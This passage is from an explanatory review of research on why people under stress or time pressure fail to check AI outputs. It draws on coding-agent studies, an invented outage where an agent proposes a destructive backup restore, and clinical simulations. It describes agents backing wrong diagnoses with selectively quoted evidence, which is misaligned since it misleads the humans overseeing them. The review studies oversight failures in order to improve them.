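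In one experiment, Swaroop and colleagues randomly assigned people to see an AI's advice either immediately or after a first answer. With the timer, people adopted 59% of the AI's bad recommendations when they saw them with the puzzle and 44% when they saw them after a first answer. Seeing the advice later seems to have preserved some checking, but people took 55 seconds per puzzle rather than 41, and their accuracy was not detectably better. Whether the extra 14 seconds are worthwhile depends on how much harm the AI's errors would do.

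Swaroop and colleagues also describe research by Cao and colleagues, who shortened each stage separately. Giving people less time before their first answer did not consistently make them rely more on the AI, and giving them less time to revise it usually made them rely less. People short of time at the revision stage may keep their first answer, which protects them from wrong advice but also stops them from using correct advice.

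The pathology experiment doesn't test this arrangement, even though the experts made their own estimates first. They made them two weeks before seeing the AI's figure beside the image, so they probably couldn't recall them for comparison. The hotel-review workers had just given their own answers, and time pressure still made them worse at rejecting wrong advice. A first judgment does little to help people check the aid when it is close to a guess, as it was for most people trying to spot fake reviews.

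## Reviewing the outputs of language models and AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with software tools. A pilot who doubts an engine alarm knows which gauges to check, but a person reviewing a language model's text or an agent's proposed command may first have to work out what evidence would show that it is wrong. This difference affects nearly every step in the explanation of how stress reduces cross-checking.

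### A wrong diagnosis during an outage

In an invented example, an engineer on call learns at 2 p.m. that an online shop can't take payments. An AI agent investigates and reports that the software release at 1:58 damaged the table of orders. It also displays a command to restore the table from the 1 p.m. backup, which will run if the engineer approves it. The diagnosis is wrong. A security certificate expired at 1:50, and payments began failing a minute later, seven minutes before the release. Restoring the backup would leave the fault in place and erase an hour of orders.

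The outage could cause acute stress, especially if managers are watching and the engineer doesn't know what to do. An engineer who has handled ten similar outages may feel time pressure but not stress.

The agent's output is likely to be the central cue because it gives a cause and a way to end the outage, even though it doesn't flash or sound like a cockpit alarm. An engineer trained to put the monitoring graphs first might treat those as central instead.

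The independent sources are the raw logs, a graph of failed payments and the colleague who made the release. To use the logs, the engineer has to write a query that picks the first payment error out of thousands of lines. The graph is in another tool, where the engineer has to choose the right measure and time range. The colleague may be in a meeting. Keinan's threatened students did not read all the options on the computer in front of them, so a frightened engineer would plausibly skip sources that take this much effort.

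The comparison itself needs little working memory. The engineer has to remember when the release happened and when the errors began, and perhaps convert one of those times between time zones. Stress did little harm to memory under light loads, so this engineer would probably recognize the contradiction after finding the first error. An engineer comparing four possible causes across several services has much more to remember, so stress could do more harm.

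### Reasons and evidence from the agent

An agent usually gives reasons for its answer, unlike a cockpit alarm or the AI in the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, which displayed only an estimate. The agent might say that the release changed the code for saving orders, and quote an error from the log at 2:00. Sankaran and Banerjee (2026), in *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, cite research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. An engineer who reads the agent's reasons may also feel that they have already looked at the evidence.

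The quoted error can be genuine and still mislead, because the agent chose it and left out the errors from 1:51. Using it to check the agent is like checking an alarm against a gauge that uses the same sensor. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a paper about an AI assistant for security analysts, cites a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which summaries written by a language model alone often omitted critical details or added errors. An engineer who opens the log directly avoids both the agent's selective quoting and the errors in its summary.

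Asking a second model helps only partly. It might catch the earlier errors if it reads the whole log, but it will probably repeat the first model's mistake if it sees only the first model's summary. Similarly, a colleague who made the release and watched it finish has evidence the agent lacks, but one who has read only the agent's diagnosis can offer a second opinion without new evidence.

### Checks that could not reveal the fault

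For some tasks, independent evidence doesn't exist until the reviewer produces it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect that the tests didn't detect. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

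In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error. A participant could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a balance of zero. Unlike a pilot checking oil pressure, the participant had no reading to look up and had to think of the test first.

The researchers traced how far participants got in each of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable outcome.

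| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| Some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| A check aimed at a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognition of the defect | 30 |
| A successful fix | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages, for a total of 28. They handed over faulty code in the other 43 tasks, or 61%.

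The consultation rate, *s*, depends on what counts as consulting. If any extra check counts, *s* is 65 in 71, or 0.92, and the recognition rate, *d*, is 30 in 65, or 0.46. If only evidence that exposed the defect counts, *s* falls to 0.49 and *d* rises to 0.86. The second version is closer to the definition of an independent source, which must be able to show that the aid is wrong. By that standard, the main problem was that people checked the wrong things. The five participants who produced evidence of the defect but missed its meaning resemble the AutoCAMS students who opened the right readings but did not take them in.

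Some participants asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests. That can work if the person understands what the tests cover, but it also lets the agent decide which risks to examine. Participants' confidence did not reliably indicate whether the code had been checked adequately. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

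The study provides no evidence that acute stress caused these failures. The researchers did not threaten participants or vary the time available. Heart and breathing measures from a watch did not reliably differ between the defects people fixed and those they missed. These measures were averaged over whole tasks, so they could have hidden a brief reaction, but they generally indicated that participants became calmer during the session.

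After seeing which of their first three solutions were correct, participants recognized the defect in 54% of silent-defect tasks in the second round, up from 31% in the first. They made extra checks about as often as before (in 91% of these tasks, compared with 92%). Practice and the discovery that the tasks contained traps could both have helped.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. In AutoCAMS, by contrast, students who had seen an early error were still careful after about 20 correct diagnoses. The figure of one in 11 comes from only six people, so the difference between the two studies may be due to chance.

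### Reading sources with ten minutes or thirty

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, recorded which sources people opened under a deadline. The 393 online participants imagined being city councillors who had to decide whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated. They wrote an essay based on seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, while people in a pilot study with no time limit had taken about 20. A chatbot that had all the documents was available for the first third of the time, the last third, throughout, or not at all.

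Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and for citing and assessing sources.

| Chatbot available | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

The effect of the chatbot's timing clearly depended on how much time people had. The abstract makes the stronger claim that having the chatbot from the start improved performance under time pressure and impaired it when time was sufficient. With ten minutes, early access was significantly better than late access, but not significantly better than no access. With thirty minutes, no two groups differed significantly in essay scores.

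The number of documents people opened is more relevant to cross-checking. People who had the chatbot from the start opened fewer documents than those who began without it, and the gap was widest while they were writing with 30 minutes available. In that case, those who had the chatbot throughout opened an average of 2.4 documents, compared with 3.6 for those who never had it. Having an AI can therefore lead people to consult fewer original sources even when they have plenty of time.

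People with less time also opened fewer documents overall, so they may simply have run out of time. Pilot participants felt that ten minutes was too short, but the main experiment did not measure anxiety or bodily stress, so it tested time pressure rather than acute stress. It also did not test whether people would catch a wrong output. The chatbot never misrepresented a document in the researchers' own trials, so relying on its summaries may have been a sensible use of ten minutes.

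### A hackathon and a research sprint

For *Quick Build, Careful Check*, Zhou, Serebrenik and Nolte (2026) studied a 28-hour programming contest but interviewed only four of its 90 participants. All four described checking or revising what the AI produced. One normally asked for small pieces of code that were easy to review, but during the contest "had to let it write a bigger chunk of code". The paper's discussion attributes this change to "participants", although only one described it. This person's account supports the idea that a deadline can make each check harder by increasing the amount to review at once.

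Another interviewee, a software engineer working on an unfamiliar data problem, often couldn't tell whether the AI was doing the right thing. More time might not have helped someone who lacked the knowledge to judge the output. All of this evidence is self-reported, and nobody measured how often the four interviewees checked the AI's output or how stressed they were.

Sankaran and Banerjee combined self-report with observation. They gave three teams of four AI researchers 100 minutes to produce a research paper with AI tools, while an observer in each team recorded what happened to the AI's outputs. In 33 recorded interactions, the teams accepted one output and modified five, and the observers recorded no decision for the other 27. The researchers may have made those decisions privately, or the observers may have fallen behind, so the missing records don't show that the outputs were used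 unchecked.

All three teams described having too much AI output to absorb, and two said they had "plowed ahead" instead of vetting the work. Under the same deadline, however, one team decided not to use AI to design its experiment, where a mistake would have been impossible to undo in the time available. Sankaran and Banerjee acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of AI from that of time pressure, since no team worked without AI or with more time.

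Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their experiment. Some said they checked less when they were rushing, when little was at stake or after the AI had been right several times. Such interviews can reveal why people think they skip checks, but people can't reliably report lapses they didn't notice, and several interviewees noticed they hadn't been paying attention only after something went wrong.

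### Skipped checks without human stress

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested language models as reviewers. Each checked a financial brief containing nine figures and could look up the figures in company filings. The reviewers were told that a lookup would take 3 minutes and an uncaught error would mean 10 hours of lost time. About 30% of the briefs had an error. When told this rate, every reviewer looked up at least one figure and no errors got through. When told the rate was 3%, 29 of 40 reviewers looked up nothing, and an error survived in 22.5% of the briefs.

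Skipping the check was correct given the instructions, because nine lookups take 27 minutes, while a 3% chance of losing 600 minutes is an expected loss of only 18 minutes. The result can't predict how people behave, but it shows that a false belief about an aid's reliability can eliminate checking without any human stress.

### Clinicians and security analysts

Evidence from more dangerous work comes mainly from simulations. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 physicians examined simulated patients with sepsis, chose doses of two drugs, and then saw recommendations they believed came from an AI. The researchers had invented the recommendations and made a third of them unsafe. Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe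 recommendations also counts cases where a physician only asked for a senior opinion.

Eye-tracking data from 19 physicians showed that they looked at the patient's monitor and chart no more often after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one. They had already studied the patient and chosen a dose, so they could compare the recommendation with their own answer from memory. The unsafe doses were also extreme, which would have made them easier to recognize. The physicians may therefore have used independent evidence without looking at the monitor and chart again. They had no time pressure, and the published measures don't include stress.

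In *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm* (Monzani, Barra and colleagues, 2026), twelve specialists each led a team treating a simulated child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, with help from a chatbot based on GPT-4. The specialists reported that filtering and verifying the chatbot's long answers added to their mental load when they had the least attention to spare. They rated its dependability at −1.1 on a scale from −3 to +3.

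Monzani and colleagues call the simulation high-stress but report neither a measure of stress nor how often the specialists checked an answer. They also had no group without the chatbot. Still, the ratings suggest that experts in an emergency may find an AI's output a nuisance rather than a central cue. They might then ignore correct advice, which is the opposite of the error the engineer risks.

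Security analysts may also be more likely to ignore an alert than to trust it too much. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites figures from the company Vectra AI, according to which security teams get an average of 4,484 alerts a day, can't deal with 67% of them, and consider 83% to be false. An analyst who has learned that certain alerts are nearly always false can reasonably give them less attention. The paper also applies findings about stress and narrowed attention to this work, but they come from earlier research on stress in general.

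Other researchers have measured bodily stress but not whether people checked the output. *Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI* (2025) found no significant change in heart and skin measures when people used the AI assistant Copilot. None of these studies induced acute stress, confirmed it, and also recorded whether people checked a language model's output. The link between acute stress and unchecked AI output is therefore inferred from the laboratory research and the resemblance between the tasks.

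### Where the explanation is most likely to transfer

That resemblance is closest when a person feels unable to cope, the harm grows by the minute, and the evidence that the AI is wrong is elsewhere and takes effort to reach. An outage, an attack on a company's network or a medical emergency can meet all these conditions. The resemblance is weakest when a developer calmly reviews code that they can test at leisure and easily undo. The developer may still check badly, as the 61% failure rate in the programming study shows, but acute stress is unlikely to be the reason.

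Whether the action can be undone also affects how much can be inferred from a skipped check. In a cockpit or an outage, the delay from checking can itself do damage. Say the outage costs the shop $1,000 a minute, a check takes three minutes, the agent is wrong 10% of the time, and the engineer would recognize 90% of its errors. The check then costs $3,000 and has a 9% chance of preventing a wrong command, so it is worth making only if the wrong command would do more than about $33,000 of damage.

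Restarting a server unnecessarily might prolong the outage by two minutes and cost $2,000. An engineer can reasonably approve a restart without checking, and the restart itself quickly tests the diagnosis. Restoring the backup could destroy $200,000 in orders, so the check is worth $18,000 on average. If engineers check restores when calm but not when frightened, a wish to save effort is a poor explanation for skipping the check, and narrowed attention becomes more plausible. A study could not distinguish these explanations if it used only commands that do little damage and can be reversed.

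High stakes, which are distinct from stress, don't necessarily reduce an AI's influence. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people were more willing to withhold judgment when money was at stake, with or without AI advice. But the advice reduced that willingness by about as much as it did when no money was at stake. For the engineer, withholding judgment would mean leaving the command unapproved and asking for help. A confident diagnosis might discourage that even if the engineer knows how much is at risk.

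### Putting contrary evidence beside the command

If stress makes people neglect evidence that takes effort to reach, the evidence should appear where they are already looking. The approval screen could show a graph of failed payments next to the agent's diagnosis, with a vertical line marking the release at 1:58. The engineer would see that the failures began before the release. Not having to search for the evidence should raise the consultation rate, and not having to remember and convert times should raise the recognition rate.

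The graph has to come directly from the monitoring system under a fixed rule, such as "plot the failure against the time of its supposed cause", because an agent that chooses the graph may select evidence that fits its diagnosis. But a fixed rule catches only the errors its designers thought of. If the certificate had expired at 1:59, the graph would have seemed to support the wrong diagnosis, and the engineer might have taken it as proof, much as participants in the programming study took passing tests as proof that their code was correct.

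Software that searches more widely for contrary evidence raises too many false alarms. Suppose the agent is right 95% of the time, and the software finds an apparent contradiction for 90% of wrong diagnoses but also for 10% of correct ones. In 1,000 diagnoses, it will display 45 real contradictions and 95 misleading ones. Engineers would learn that about two in three are misleading, and might start to ignore them all.

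Dissanayake and colleagues propose something similar for code, such as marking the requirements that passing tests don't cover, but they did not evaluate it. Their participants readily noticed defects when a failed test and a comment revealed them. This is weak support for the graph, because participants couldn't finish the task until the tests passed, whereas the engineer could ignore the graph.

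The general approach has some support. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* cites a study of analysts working with language models in a live security center, which advises presenting evidence rather than recommendations. Sankaran and Banerjee cite research in which explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer easier to verify. Another option is to hide the diagnosis until the engineer asks for it. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, cites a 2025 finding by Nair and colleagues that misleading advice influenced people less when they had requested it. These results concern how people use advice and don't establish that any of the designs would work under acute stress.

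An outage drill could test the graph under stress. Researchers would put half the engineers under stress, give the graph to half of each group, and have the agent propose one destructive command based on a wrong diagnosis. They would record what each engineer opened before deciding, and ask immediately afterward when the failures had begun. If stress stops engineers from looking for evidence, the graph should prevent more wrong approvals in the stressed group than in the calm one. An equal benefit in both groups would suggest that the graph helps mainly by making checks easier. If stressed engineers look at the graph but can't say when the failures began, then making the evidence easier to reach was not enough to help them understand it.
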